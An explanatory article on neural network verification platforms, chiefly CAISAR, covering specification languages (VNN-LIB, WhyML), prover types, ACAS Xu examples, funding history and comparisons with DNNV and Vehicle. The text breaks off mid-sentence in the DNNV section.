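# Platforms that send one neural network specification to several provers: CAISAR and its alternatives

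## Why a platform is placed between engineers and neural network provers

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained network behaves on every input in a stated set, whereas testing covers only the inputs someone thought to try. A prover is a program that attempts such a proof or looks for an input that refutes it. Researchers have written more than twenty provers, which differ in the files they read, the kinds of model they handle and the questions they can settle. A platform is software that lets an engineer write a requirement once, then translates it for several provers, runs them and reports the results. Examples include CAISAR (Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Safety and Robustness), from the French public research institute CEA-List, and DNNV and Vehicle, from university groups.

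### What a proof about a network establishes

Girard-Satabin, Alberti and colleagues (2022), in *CAISAR*, the workshop paper that introduced the platform, write the general form of a verification problem as

$$\forall x \in \mathcal{X},\quad P(x) \Rightarrow Q(f(x), x)$$

Here $f$ is the network and $\mathcal{X}$ is its input space. $P$ is an assumption about the input, and $Q$ is a requirement on the output that may also refer to the input. The whole statement is called the property. An input that satisfies $P$ but violates $Q$ is a counterexample, and a single one refutes the property. Testing cannot prove the property in practice, because even a small network accepts far more inputs than anyone could run.

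The field's usual example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. CAISAR's *Functional properties of ACAS-Xu*, a tutorial for users of the platform, describes a flat plane with two aircraft on it: the "ownship", which carries the system, and an approaching "intruder". The original system has seven inputs:

- the speed of the ownship, $v_{own}$, and of the intruder, $v_{int}$;
- the distance between them, $\rho$;
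- the angle to the intruder, measured from the ownship's heading, $\theta$;
- the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's, $\psi$;
- the time until vertical separation, $\tau$;
- the previous advisory, $a_{prev}$.

The outputs are scores for five advisories: clear of conflict (COC), weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Researchers mostly verify the version that Guy Katz and colleagues used in 2017 to present Reluplex, an early prover. That version has 45 networks, one for each pair of values for $\tau$ and $a_{prev}$, so each network takes the five remaining inputs.

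Katz and colleagues proposed ten properties for these networks. The first, $\phi_1$, concerns an intruder that is far away and much slower than the ownship. In that situation the COC score must stay at or below a fixed threshold:

$$\rho \geq 55947.691 \;\wedge\; v_{own} \geq 1145 \;\wedge\; v_{int} \leq 60 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{COC} \leq 1500$$

The third, $\phi_3$, covers an intruder directly ahead and flying towards the ownship. In that case, COC must not have the lowest score, so the system must not announce that the way is clear. ACAS Xu became the standard benchmark because requirements like these are easy to write for it. It has only five inputs, each a physical quantity that an aviation engineer would recognise.

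Most networks offer nothing comparable. Nobody knows how to write $P$ for "the picture contains a pedestrian" as a condition on hundreds of thousands of pixel values. Researchers have therefore concentrated on a property that needs no description of the picture's content. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, define local robustness for a given input $x$ and a bound $\epsilon$ as

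$$\forall x'.\; \|x - x'\| \leq \epsilon \Rightarrow f(x) = f(x')$$

This property holds if changing $x$ by at most $\epsilon$ never changes the network's decision. CAISAR's standard library measures the change with the $l_\infty$ distance, so each pixel may change by up to $\epsilon$ independently of the others. The guarantee covers only the neighbourhood of one input, and a network that misclassifies $x$ and all its neighbours in the same way still satisfies it.

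### ONNX and VNN-LIB

To run a prover, an engineer needs the network in one file and the property in another. The common choice for the network is ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), which machine learning frameworks such as PyTorch and TensorFlow support. An ONNX file describes a graph without loops, in which the nodes are operators and the edges carry arrays of numbers between them. Alberti and colleagues counted 193 operators in the standard, but a plain feed-forward network is a chain of only two. "Gemm" multiplies by a matrix of weights and can add a constant, and "Relu" replaces every negative number with zero.

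For the property, the common choice is VNN-LIB. Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNNLIB and CoCoNet*, present it as a shared standard for a field that lacked one, with a companion tool, CoCoNet, for converting and displaying networks. VNN-LIB borrows its syntax from SMT-LIB, the input language of general-purpose logic solvers. In version 1.0, the query for $\phi_1$ looks like this, with the repetitive lines left out:

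```
(declare-const X_0 Real)          ; distance to the intruder
(declare-const Y_0 Real)          ; score of COC
; ... X_1 to X_4 and Y_1 to Y_4 in the same way
(assert (>= X_0 0.6))
(assert (<= X_0 0.6798577687))
; ... a lower and an upper bound for X_1 to X_4
(assert (>= Y_0 3.9911256459))
```

The last line is the reverse of the requirement. The property demands a COC score at or below the threshold, and the query asks for an input that puts the score at or above it. (The boundary value itself counts as a violation here, which errs on the safe side.) Many provers work this way round. They search for a solution to the negated problem,

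$$\exists x \in \mathcal{X},\quad P(x) \wedge \neg Q(f(x), x)$$

and if there is none, the property holds. If they find one, the solution is the counterexample.

The numbers in the query also differ from those in $\phi_1$ because the networks work on rescaled values. Someone has to subtract about 7.519 from the threshold of 1500 and divide the result by about 373.95, which gives 3.991. The VNN-LIB file does not record this calculation or identify the network it belongs to. As Alberti and colleagues formalise VNN-LIB, a specification can only put bounds on each input and output and require one output to be lower than certain others. That is enough for local robustness, which the format was designed for, but not for a property that relates two networks.

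### How provers reach a verdict

A network small enough to check by hand shows how the main families of provers differ. It takes one number $x$ between −1 and 1, computes $\max(0, x)$ and $\max(0, -x)$, and adds the two. The output is the absolute value of $x$, so it never exceeds 1. Suppose each prover must show that the output is at most 1.5.

Provers based on constraint solving turn the network and the negated property into one system of equations and inequalities, then search for a solution. The search is difficult because each Relu unit behaves differently for positive and negative inputs, so $n$ units give up to $2^n$ combinations to examine. Some provers use SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solving, which combines logical case analysis with arithmetic. Others use mixed-integer linear programming, an optimisation method that can represent each unit's two modes with an on/off variable.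 Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, runs a modified simplex algorithm and handles Relu constraints only as they become necessary.

Abstract interpretation sends the whole set of inputs through the network at once, using a simple shape guaranteed to contain every value the network can reach. With plain intervals, each of the two terms in the example lies between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. The true maximum is 1, but intervals don't record that the two terms are never large together. Since 2 is more than 1.5, the analysis is inconclusive. If the enclosing shape does meet the requirement, every concrete behaviour of the network meets it too (Chihani, 2023, *Characterizing AI Trustworthiness through Formal and Empirical Methods*). PyRAT, CEA-List's own prover, uses intervals with symbolic relations and two richer kinds of shape, which preserve some of the links between values.

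Branch and bound splits the problem into cases, computes bounds for each, and splits again wherever the bounds are too loose. In the example, one split at $x = 0$ is enough. On either side, one term is zero and the other is at most 1, so the sum is at most 1 and the proof is complete. α,β-CROWN, which won the field's annual competition, VNN-COMP, in 2021, splits on individual neurons. PyRAT splits the input range when the network has few inputs, so the families overlap in practice.

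A prover is sound if it never answers Valid when a counterexample exists. It is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches Valid or Invalid. Interval analysis without splitting is sound but incomplete, as the example showed. Marabou's method is complete. Soundness and completeness are properties of the algorithm, and a bug in its implementation can break either one.

CAISAR reports five verdicts. Valid means that no counterexample exists, and Invalid means that the property fails. Unknown means that the prover finished without deciding, Timeout means that it ran out of time, and Failure means that something went wrong, typically a crash inside the prover. An engineer learns about the network only from Valid and Invalid, since the other three verdicts describe how the prover's run ended.

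### Too many provers to choose from

In 2022, Girard-Satabin and colleagues counted more than 20 tools that researchers had "produced, upgraded or abandoned" in less than five years. The differences among these tools matter more than their number. Some read ONNX, while others require the native format of PyTorch or TensorFlow, or NNet, a format made for verification. Most handle only neural networks, but SAVer handles only support vector machines, an older kind of classifier that industry still uses. By 2025, Alberti and colleagues found no sign that anyone was still developing SAVer. Marabou does not accept properties that contain an "or". $\phi_3$ contains one because COC is not the lowest score if the first *or* the second *or* a later alternative scores below it.

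Performance varies just as much and is hard to predict. The CAISAR tutorial gives two provers ten minutes each on the same ACAS Xu problems. On $\phi_1$, Marabou times out, while nnenum, a prover that starts from rough enclosing shapes and refines them, returns Valid. On $\phi_3$, Marabou proves the property for one network and times out on another, although the two statements differ only in the network they name. nnenum proves both. These results show that even a complete prover can fail to finish in the time available, and that an engineer who had only Marabou would have had no answer to $\phi_1$. They come from a few runs on one benchmark, so they do not show that nnenum is better in general.

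The competition's rankings, which placed α,β-CROWN first and Marabou fifth in 2021, give engineers some guidance. But a ranking averages over benchmarks that the participants proposed, while an engineer has one network and one property. Alberti and colleagues cite a 2024 assessment by Matthias König and colleagues, who found that competition results capture only one of many aspects of a prover's quality. A prover may be unsuitable, or just slow, because of the property or some detail of how the model was built.

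Trying several provers is the obvious remedy, but it takes a lot of work without a platform. Each prover needs its own encoding of the problem, and writing these encodings takes different skills because a modelling choice that suits mixed-integer programming may be unusable in an SMT solver. The results may not be directly comparable either. Each manual translation can also introduce an error in a bound or a rescaling. This risk seems the most serious for safety work, because a prover given the wrong query can correctly return Valid for a property that nobody meant to check.

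Conventional software went through a similar phase. The tools developed in response included Why3, a platform that sends proof tasks about ordinary programs to many different provers, and Frama-C, which gathers analysers for the C language. CAISAR's developers first tried using Frama-C for neural networks, but converting the networks into C programs it could analyse was difficult, and its analysis scaled so poorly that a naive Python tool written for neural networks quickly outperformed it. They then built CAISAR on Why3 and its specification language, WhyML, and added what Why3 lacked for machine learning.

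CAISAR's developers said in 2022 that, ideally, users should not have to decide which prover fits their problem. CAISAR has not reached that goal. In the tutorial, the user still names the prover on the command line, and in 2025 Alberti and colleagues reported that they were still working on heuristics to recommend one based on past successful runs. But the platform does save users from rewriting the specification for each prover. Switching from Marabou to nnenum means changing one word in a command, so it is practical to try both.

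### The programmes behind CAISAR

CEA-List is the digital systems institute of the CEA, France's atomic and alternative energy commission. OCaml's *package caisar* (2025), the release history in the programming language's package index, dates the first public version of CAISAR to 13 July 2022, eleven days before its developers presented it at a workshop. Version 5.0 followed on 19 December 2025, and the index has since added version 6.0. French state programmes supplied most of the money and industrial problems over those years.

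The earliest was a *Grand Défi* ("grand challenge"), one of a series of public investment programmes for breakthrough technologies. It aimed to secure, certify and improve the reliability of systems that use AI. IRT SystemX, a public-private research institute, managed its technological part, Confiance.ai, from January 2021. The partners announced a budget of €45 million for 2021 to 2024 in *Programme « Confiance.ai »* (2021), and the transport minister said that €30 million of it was public investment. *AMI programme scientifique confiance.ai* (2021), an earlier call for academic contributions, instead gives €30 million as the funding for the whole Grand Défi, of which Confiance.ai was one of three parts. The accounts differ on what the €30 million covered, but either way the state paid a large part and industry much of the rest.

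Nine of Confiance.ai's thirteen founding partners were companies: Air Liquide, Airbus, Atos, Naval Group, Renault, Safran, Sopra Steria, Thales and Valeo. The programme first targeted cars, aviation, energy, digital services, manufacturing, defence and shipping. These industries all build products whose failure can seriously hurt people or damage property, which explains their interest in verification. They wanted to design, validate and qualify AI components at lower cost, and they expected regulators and certification bodies to demand proof that the components work properly. Julien Chiaroni, who directed the Grand Défi, said that Confiance.ai would supply a technical framework for the AI regulation the European Union was then drafting.

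CAISAR was developed within this programme. CEA-List's *AI robustness and safety characterization software* lists three uses as of July 2024. Two are public benchmarks: ACAS Xu, and the robustness of classifiers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The third is weld inspection at Renault, where a network judges from a photograph whether a weld is sound or defective. CEA-List does not say which properties CAISAR checked there or what the results were. The institute has written more about a related tool, AIMOS, which CAISAR can call alongside its provers. CEA-List reports that AIMOS compared how reliably different models judged photographs of rear-axle welds when the image quality was poor. AIMOS tests models by transforming images and checking whether the answers stay consistent, which can expose a weakness but cannot prove that none exists.

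Confiance.ai ended in September 2024, according to ActuIA's *Confiance.ai a European roadmap for the industrialization of trustworthy AI*. A new body, the European Trustworthy AI Association, maintains its methods and tools. In June 2026, IRT SystemX's *Industrial and responsible AI* announced a four-year successor project, CSIA, on generative AI and on systems that combine neural networks with other techniques. Naval Group, Safran, Sopra Steria and Thales have joined it, but the CEA is not among its nine initial partners.

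DeepGreen is a CEA-led project on AI that runs on small devices close to where the data arise. France 2030, a national investment plan, funds it. CEA's *Les partenaires du projet DeepGreen lancent la première plateforme open source* (2023) names 19 partners, including Airbus, Dassault Aviation, EDF, the missile maker MBDA and the chip designer Kalray, and lists the target markets as aeronautics, space, defence, energy, factories and health. The partners' main product is a software platform for fitting networks onto such devices, now called Eclipse Aidge. One of their four aims is trust, which they describe in terms of methods for evaluating and qualifying critical functions. In 2024, CEA-List planned to apply CAISAR to DeepGreen's embedded networks. A year later, Alberti and colleagues listed the project among CAISAR's industrial uses but did not describe a case. DeepGreen appears to be still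 running. CEA-List's *CompressorN a ready-to-use neural network compression solution for edge AI* (2025) refers to it in the present tense, and Arnez's undated page *DeepGreen Project* lists it as ongoing.

SAIF (Safe AI through Formal Methods) is a research project with no industrial members. SAIF's *Safe AI through Formal Methods*, the slides from its opening meeting in November 2023, lists seven teams from Inria, CEA-List and French universities. Caterina Urban coordinates the project with Zakaria Chihani. France 2030 also funds this project through the national research agency ANR, as part of an AI research programme with €73 million over five years, according to CNRS's *The 'Artificial Intelligence' acceleration PEPR*. The project aims to apply decades of experience with program proofs to the specification, design and validation of machine learning systems, according to SAIF's *[S]afe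 [AI] through [F]ormal Methods*. One of the project's tasks is to build an "open, modular, unifying verification framework", and CEA-List is starting from CAISAR. The project was active in April 2026, when the teams held a two-day meeting that included their annual progress review with the ANR, according to SAIF (2026).

The industrial work that would best show CAISAR's usefulness is not public. In 2022 its developers mentioned an industrial benchmark, a model that combines a neural network with a support vector machine, but said they were "unable to further discuss" it. In 2025 they wrote that the platform was mature enough for industrial use on non-public cases, but illustrated it with simple examples. The companies have kept the properties, models and verdicts from those cases. Outsiders can rerun ACAS Xu, MNIST and the small demonstrations that accompany the papers, so any independent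 judgement of the platform has to start from those.

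## What CAISAR's language can state that VNN-LIB 1.0 cannot

The VNN-LIB query for $\phi_1$ is a flat list of assertions about numbered variables. By convention, names that begin with X stand for the network's inputs and names that begin with Y for its outputs. A version 1.0 query cannot name a second network, apply the same network to a second input or define a function. Its only quantifier is an implicit "there exists an input" that covers the whole file.

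*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) sets out the theory behind the format's successor, released in December 2025, and explains why version 1.0 needed replacing. Version 1.0 assumes one network with a single input array and a single output array. It has no formal grammar, no types and no mathematical definition of what a query means. Without types, an engineer cannot tell a prover whether to calculate with real numbers or with the rounded floating-point numbers that the network uses when it runs.

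Engineers also cannot introduce variables of their own. Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey (2024), in *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries*, illustrate this with a network $f$ that takes two numbers. The engineer wants to know whether there are positive numbers $a_0$ and $a_1$ for which $f(a_0 + a_1,\, a_0 - a_1)$ is positive. In SMT-LIB, one would declare $a_0$ and $a_1$ and add two equations that link them to the network's inputs. VNN-LIB only has variables for the inputs themselves, $x_0 = a_0 + a_1$ and $x_1 = a_0 - a_1$, and for the output $y$. So somebody has to solve the equations first and write the conditions in terms of the solution:

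$$\tfrac{1}{2}(x_0 + x_1) > 0 \;\wedge\; \tfrac{1}{2}(x_0 - x_1) > 0 \;\wedge\; y > 0$$

This is school algebra with two variables, but an MNIST picture has 784 pixels. Even a plain robustness query for one picture needs a lower and an upper bound for each pixel, 1,568 bounds in total.

### Does VNN-LIB 1.0 have an "or"?

Published accounts differ on whether VNN-LIB 1.0 allows "or". Alberti and colleagues write that VNN-LIB restricts specifications to conjunctions (conditions joined by "and"). Roy and colleagues write that version 2.0 has the same logical connectives as version 1.0, and the grammar of 2.0 contains both "and" and "or". Later in their paper, Alberti and colleagues also describe VNN-LIB as a fragment of quantifier-free linear real arithmetic, a logic that includes "or".

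Part of the disagreement comes from the difference between a property and a query. Alberti and colleagues give a formula for the property, and the prover receives its negation as the query. Negating an "and" produces an "or". For a digit classifier, robustness requires the correct digit to score at least as high as each of the nine others, so the query is whether the first of those nine can score higher, or the second, and so on. For $\phi_3$, the property contains the "or", and its negation is a plain "and".

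The remaining limits seem to come from how provers implement VNN-LIB 1.0. According to Roy and colleagues, prover developers implemented mutually incompatible variants of it because it had no formal grammar. *Verifying a specification*, in the manual for the Vehicle platform, warns that prover queries often do not support disjunction. So the format most likely has an "or" that some provers cannot handle.

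An engineer can express almost as much without "or", because a search for a solution to "A or B" succeeds exactly when a search for A or a search for B succeeds. For the digit classifier, nine queries without an "or" can replace one query with it, and the property holds if none of the nine has a solution. The restriction to linear constraints is similarly minor. The grammar of version 2.0 lets an engineer multiply two variables, and Roy and colleagues say that its arithmetic operations are those of 1.0, but Daggitt and colleagues note that few provers accept nonlinear constraints. The lack of a second network or a second application of the same network is harder to work around, because no number of separate queries about one run of one network can express a comparison between two runs.

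### How CAISAR extends WhyML

WhyML, the language of Why3, already had most of what a specification needs: types, functions, "if", "and", "or", "not", and the quantifiers `forall` and `exists`. It had no notion of a trained model. CAISAR's developers added one in version 1.0, in December 2023, together with vectors and datasets. A model in CAISAR's WhyML is a function that takes a vector and returns a vector. It is pure, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same input and changes nothing else. The main additions are these:

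| Expression | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `read_model "f.onnx"` | the model stored in that file |
| `m @@ v` | the output vector of model `m` on input vector `v` |
| `v[i]` | element `i` of vector `v`, counting from 0 |
| `length v` | the number of elements in `v` |
| `has_length v n` | true if `v` has `n` elements |
| `mapi v g` | `v` with the function `g` applied to each element |
| `read_dataset "d.csv"` | a list of labelled examples |

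The application operator `@@` makes the biggest difference. Since `m @@ v` is an ordinary expression, an engineer can write it twice with different inputs, subtract one result from the other, or pass a result to another model.

Engineers can also name the parts of a specification. A `predicate` is a named condition, such as "the intruder is distant and slow", and a `function` is a named calculation. A function can have a contract, in which `requires` clauses specify what must be true of the input and `ensures` clauses specify what must then be true of the result. These clauses correspond to $P$ and $Q$ in the general form of a verification problem. A `goal` is a complete statement to prove. WhyML is strongly typed, so CAISAR rejects a specification that, for example, applies a model to a single number.

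WhyML itself does not define the additions. Alberti and colleagues explain that CAISAR's interpreter gives them their meaning by evaluating whatever it can, such as the element of a known vector or the rows of a dataset, before any prover runs. An assessor who wants to know exactly what `@@` means therefore has to trust the interpreter's code.

### Comparing two networks

Engineers often replace a network with a smaller or less precise copy so that it fits on a small device. They then need to know how far the copy's output can drift from the original's. Alberti and colleagues give a specification for this, shown here with shorter variable names:

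```
1  goal equality_up_to_delta:
2    let full  = Model.read_model "full.onnx" in
3    let small = Model.read_model "small.onnx" in
4    let delta = (0.125:t) in
5    forall x. Vector.has_length x 5 ->
6    (forall i. 0 <= i < Vector.length x -> 0.0 .<= x[i] .<= 1.0) ->
7    let a = full @@ x in
8    let b = small @@ x in
9    .- delta .<= a[0] .- b[0] .<= delta
```

Line 1 names the goal. Lines 2 and 3 load the two networks. Line 4 sets the tolerance, a floating-point number (type `t`), to 0.125. Line 5 starts the claim, which covers every vector `x` with five elements. The arrow means "implies", so each condition before an arrow is an assumption. Line 6 adds the assumption that every element lies between 0 and 1. (Operators on floating-point numbers have a dot, as in `0.0 .<= x[i]`, and operators on whole numbers don't, as in `0 <= i`.) Lines 7 and 8 run both networks on the same input.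 Line 9 requires the two results to differ by at most 0.125.

In mathematical notation, with $f$ and $g$ for the networks, the goal is

$$\forall x \in [0,1]^5,\quad |f(x)_0 - g(x)_0| \leq 0.125$$

VNN-LIB 1.0 cannot state that the outputs of two networks differ by at most a given tolerance, because it has no names for the outputs of a second network. Engineers have worked around this by merging the two networks into one ONNX file by hand and writing the query about the merged file. The subtraction might then be in the network and the tolerance in the query, so that no single document contains the whole requirement.

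The readable form also lets a reviewer spot a gap by reading nine lines, without opening either network. Alberti and colleagues describe the goal as a bound on the difference between the networks' output vectors, but line 9 compares only element 0. That is enough for networks with one output. For networks with five outputs, such as those of ACAS Xu, the goal could hold however much the other four outputs differed. Adding a `forall` over the output index would cover them all.

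### Passing a perturbed input through two networks

Many systems chain models together, with one network cleaning up or compressing an image and another classifying it. Proving each network robust on its own does not settle whether the chain is robust, because the classifier receives whatever the earlier network produces. Another specification by Alberti and colleagues covers the whole chain, again with some names changed here:

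```
1  goal sequencing:
2    let nn1 = Model.read_model "nn1.onnx" in
3    let nn2 = Model.read_model "nn2.onnx" in
4    let samples = Dataset.read_dataset "samples.csv" in
5    let eps = (0.01:t) in
6    CSV.forall_ samples (fun label e ->
7      forall p. has_length p (length e) ->
8      FeatureVector.valid feature_bounds p ->
9      let change = p - e in
10     ClassRobustVector.bounded_by_epsilon change eps ->
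11     let mid = nn1 @@ p in
12     let out = nn2 @@ mid in
13     forall j. Label.valid label_bounds j -> j <> label ->
14     out[label] .>= out[j])
```

Lines 2 to 5 load the two networks and a file of labelled examples, and set the largest allowed change to 0.01. Line 6 repeats everything below it for each example, with `e` for the example's data and `label` for its correct class. Line 7 introduces `p`, an arbitrary vector of the same length as `e`. Line 8 keeps the elements of `p` within the permitted range so that, for instance, no pixel is brighter than white. The specification defines this range elsewhere, along with the range of labels used on line 13. Lines 9 and 10 subtract `e` from `p` and require each element of the difference to be at most 0.01 in absolute value.

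Lines 11 and 12 run the two networks in sequence, using the output of the first, `mid`, as the input of the second. Lines 13 and 14 require the correct class to score at least as high as every other valid class `j`.

Local robustness compares the network's decision on the changed input with its decision on the original, whereas this goal compares it with the label in the file. A change of zero is within the limit, so `p` may equal `e`, and the goal fails for any example the chain already misclassifies, even without perturbation. The goal therefore combines accuracy on the listed examples with robustness around them. Because `.>=` on line 14 includes equality, the goal also allows a tie between the correct class and a wrong one, which the software that reads the scores might resolve either way.

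The CAISAR specification has the same length for one example or a thousand, and for five inputs or 784. VNN-LIB 1.0 would need separate input bounds for each example, or 156,800 bounds for 100 MNIST pictures, and would still have no variable for `mid`. CAISAR joins the two networks into a single graph, then generates the low-level queries itself.

### ACAS Xu property 1 in physical units

Even for one network, a specification can be hard to check if it uses the network's internal scale. ACAS Xu's property $\phi_1$ shows this well. Its thresholds are physical quantities and an unscaled COC score, while the networks work on rescaled values. A raw network output $z$ corresponds to a score $s$ by

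$$s = 373.94992\,z + 7.51888$$

For the threshold of 1500, this gives

$$z = \frac{1500 - 7.51888}{373.94992} = \frac{1492.48112}{373.94992} \approx 3.9911$$

A VNN-LIB query contains only the result. CAISAR's WhyML can contain the calculation. The central function in the specification by Alberti and colleagues has roughly this form:

```
let run_phi1 (i: input) : t
  requires { has_length i 5 /\ valid_input i }  (* five readings in range *)
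  requires { intruder_distant_and_slow i }      (* the situation in phi_1 *)
  ensures  { result .<= (1500.0:t) }            (* the COC score *)
= let scaled = normalize_input i in
  let raw = (nn @@ scaled)[clear_of_conflict] in
  denormalize_output raw
```

The input `i` holds the five physical quantities. The function rescales them, runs the network, picks out the COC score and converts it back to the original scale. The contract above it mentions only physical quantities and the threshold of 1500. Elsewhere in the file, `normalize_input` subtracts a mean from each input and divides by a range, and `denormalize_output` multiplies by 373.94992 and adds 7.51888. (The file gives both constants to dozens of decimal places, because it spells out the exact value of each floating-point number.)

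A reviewer who compares the two files with the requirement sees the following:

| Requirement | VNN-LIB 1.0 | CAISAR |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at least 55947.691 | `(>= X_0 0.6)` | a condition on the physical distance, inside a named predicate |
| COC score within 1500 | `(>= Y_0 3.9911256459)` | `result .<= 1500.0` |
| How the scales relate | absent | two named functions |

To approve the VNN-LIB line about the score, the reviewer must know that `Y_0` is COC, that the inequality is reversed, and which two constants the network's designers used, none of which is in the file. Daggitt and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for this difference between the variables people reason with and the variables in a query.

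Some mistakes in translating a requirement into a query are easy to notice. If an engineer forgets to reverse the inequality, the prover quickly finds an input with a low COC score and returns it as a counterexample. The engineer sees an ordinary, harmless situation and realises that something is wrong. Other mistakes can go unnoticed. If the engineer divides by 373.94992 but forgets to subtract 7.51888 first, the bound becomes 4.0112 instead of 3.9911. It looks just as plausible but corresponds to a score of about 1507.5, so a prover could return Valid for a network that exceeds the real threshold. If the engineer copies 1500 into the query without rescaling it, the bound corresponds to a score of about 560,932. The networks are unlikely ever to produce such a score, so the prover would probably return Valid.

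Writing the requirement in physical units removes these hand calculations, but an engineer still has to supply the right constants. The rescaling happens in the software around the network, so a typical ONNX file does not record the constants and CAISAR cannot check them. However, a reviewer can now find each constant in one place, next to a function name that explains its purpose.

Small discrepancies can survive in the readable form as well. Alberti and colleagues print $\phi_1$ with a strict inequality, "below 1500", but their code has `.<=`, "at most 1500". The VNN-LIB query matches the strict version. The two versions differ only at exactly 1500, which hardly matters for aircraft, but a reader can notice the difference at a glance in the WhyML file. It is harder to see in the VNN-LIB query, where the bound is written as 3.9911256459.

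### What each version added

CAISAR's language reached this point over three years. The release history in OCaml's package index gives the main steps:

| Version | Date | Additions to what users can specify |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | June 2023 | robustness over a CSV file of examples; first, experimental form of the new language |
| 1.0 | December 2023 | vectors, datasets and application of models in WhyML |
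| 2.0 | June 2024 | proofs about several networks at once; explicit rescaling for ACAS Xu |
| 4.0 | June 2025 | quantised networks; support vector machines for all provers |
| 5.0 | December 2025 | global robustness |

The index also lists version 6.0 without describing what changed, so 5.0 is the latest version with documented additions to the language.

Daggitt and colleagues, who develop Vehicle, write that languages such as CAISAR's allow only a single application of a single network. *CAISAR release 2.0*, the developers' announcement of that version, describes much the same limit. Before that release, users could write a specification about several networks, but the platform could not translate it into a prover's query. Version 2.0 removed that obstacle "within particular patterns", so the criticism no longer holds as stated, but the platform still accepts some specifications that it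 cannot translate.

**Support vector machines.** A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes by comparing an input with selected training examples. For more than two classes, the SVMs that CAISAR handles compare every pair of classes and score each class by the number of comparisons it wins. With ten classes there are 45 comparisons, and each class scores from 0 to 9. Since version 2.0, engineers can write `svm @@ x` to apply an SVM to an input, just as they would for a network. Since version 4.0, CAISAR can also convert the whole SVM into the same kind of graph as a network, so it can be sent to provers built for networks.

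Alberti and colleagues tested this on ten robustness problems with an SVM trained on MNIST. PyRAT, called through CAISAR, gave the same ten answers (eight Valid and two Invalid) as SAVer, the specialised SVM prover. PyRAT took about 20 seconds per problem and SAVer about 0.05 seconds or less, so the general route is several hundred times slower for robustness. However, it can also check other kinds of property, which SAVer cannot. Ten problems on one linear SVM, the simplest kind, are weak evidence that the translation is correct in general, but they would probably have exposed a gross error.

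**Quantised networks.** Quantisation replaces a network's numbers with less precise ones, often small integers, to save memory and energy. Since version 4.0, CAISAR can read the ONNX operators that quantised networks use. With the goal `equality_up_to_delta`, an engineer can then state how closely a quantised network must follow its original, a natural requirement for the embedded systems in DeepGreen. The release notes cover only loading such networks and specifying properties about them. Proving those properties also requires a prover that supports the same operators.

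**Global robustness.** Local robustness protects the neighbourhood of one chosen input. The obvious way to extend it to the whole input space is

$$\forall x, x' \in \mathcal{X},\quad \|x - x'\| \leq \epsilon \Rightarrow f(x) = f(x')$$

This version is too strong for almost any useful classifier. Take one input that the network labels "cat" and another that it labels "dog", and move from one to the other in steps smaller than $\epsilon$. If all the points on the way belong to $\mathcal{X}$, the label must change at some step, and the two inputs on either side of that step violate the property. A workable definition has to give way somewhere. It can, for instance, ignore inputs on which the network is unsure, or limit how much the output scores may change instead of forbidding a new label. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) uses the latter idea in its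 definition of robustness around a given input, and it carries over directly:

$$\forall x, x' \in \mathcal{X},\quad \|x - x'\| \leq \epsilon \Rightarrow \|f(x) - f(x')\| \leq \delta$$

Both formulas apply $f$ twice, so VNN-LIB 1.0 can express neither. The same is true of monotonicity, the requirement that raising a certain input never lowers the output (for example, that a higher income never reduces a credit score). In WhyML, an engineer can write `nn @@ x` and `nn @@ y` in the same goal. Such goals are harder to prove because the prover must consider pairs of inputs. For MNIST, that means 1,568 free pixel values, which range over the whole input space instead of a small box around one picture.

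### What the language still cannot deliver

CAISAR needs the length of every vector before it calls a prover. The interpreter replaces a statement about all the elements of `x` with separate statements about `x[0]`, `x[1]` and so on, which it cannot do if the number of elements is unknown. Both example goals therefore contain `has_length`, and if a user leaves it out, CAISAR requests it. The restriction adds one line to a specification for images of a fixed size or the five inputs of ACAS Xu. To make a claim about texts of any length, a user has to write a separate claim for each length that matters.

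Alternating quantifiers are a deeper problem. Suppose a bank wants to show that every rejected applicant could obtain a loan through some realistic change in their circumstances:

$$\forall x\; \exists x',\quad \text{rejected}(x) \Rightarrow \big(\text{realistic}(x, x') \wedge \text{accepted}(x')\big)$$

WhyML's grammar allows this statement, but CAISAR does not directly support translating it. A counterexample would be a rejected applicant for whom *every* realistic change fails. Neural network provers can search for an applicant, but they cannot confirm in the same search that all of that applicant's options fail. Daggitt and colleagues exclude such statements from Vehicle for the same reason, and consider the restriction unavoidable with current provers.

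Conditional expressions are a milder case. WhyML and ONNX both have "if", but few provers support the ONNX operator. Alberti and colleagues therefore let CAISAR move only simple arithmetic into a network's graph.

Even a goal that meets all these conditions can remain undecided. Alberti and colleagues ran both of the two-network goals, which best show what CAISAR's language adds to VNN-LIB 1.0. For `equality_up_to_delta`, every prover they tried timed out. For `sequencing`, nnenum and PyRAT timed out after one hour, and the plain version of Marabou could not run because it lacks some of the operators needed to join the networks. Only maraboupy, Marabou's Python interface, returned an answer, Invalid. That answer may be wrong, because in the same paper maraboupy reported counterexamples to ACAS Xu properties that other provers had proved.

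## How DNNV and Vehicle differ from CAISAR

DNNV and Vehicle are university projects that started from the same idea as CAISAR. DNNV, from the University of Virginia, is designed to make as many provers as possible accept the same problem. Vehicle, developed mainly at British universities and the University of Western Australia, runs only one prover, but it can also use the specification to train the network and to support a proof about the system that contains the network.

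### DNNV adapts the problem to the prover

In *DNNV*, Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer (2021) compared the input formats of 13 provers and found little overlap. Reluplex and Neurify had their properties written into the source code, so anyone with a new property had to change the prover. DNNV takes an ONNX network, a property in a language called DNNP and the name of one prover. It simplifies the network, rewrites the property, translates both into the prover's format, runs the prover and reports the result.

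A DNNP file looks much like a Python script. It begins with imports and definitions and ends with one logical formula, built from functions such as `Forall`, `And`, `Or` and `Implies`. DNNV's *Introduction to DNNP* says that the parser does not yet accept every Python expression.

**Simplifying the network.** DNNV replaces unusual operators with common ones that compute the same function. Batch normalisation, for example, rescales the values inside a network using statistics from training. Suppose a layer computes $Wx + b$, and batch normalisation then subtracts $\mu$, divides by $\sigma$, multiplies by $\gamma$ and adds $\beta$. The two steps together give

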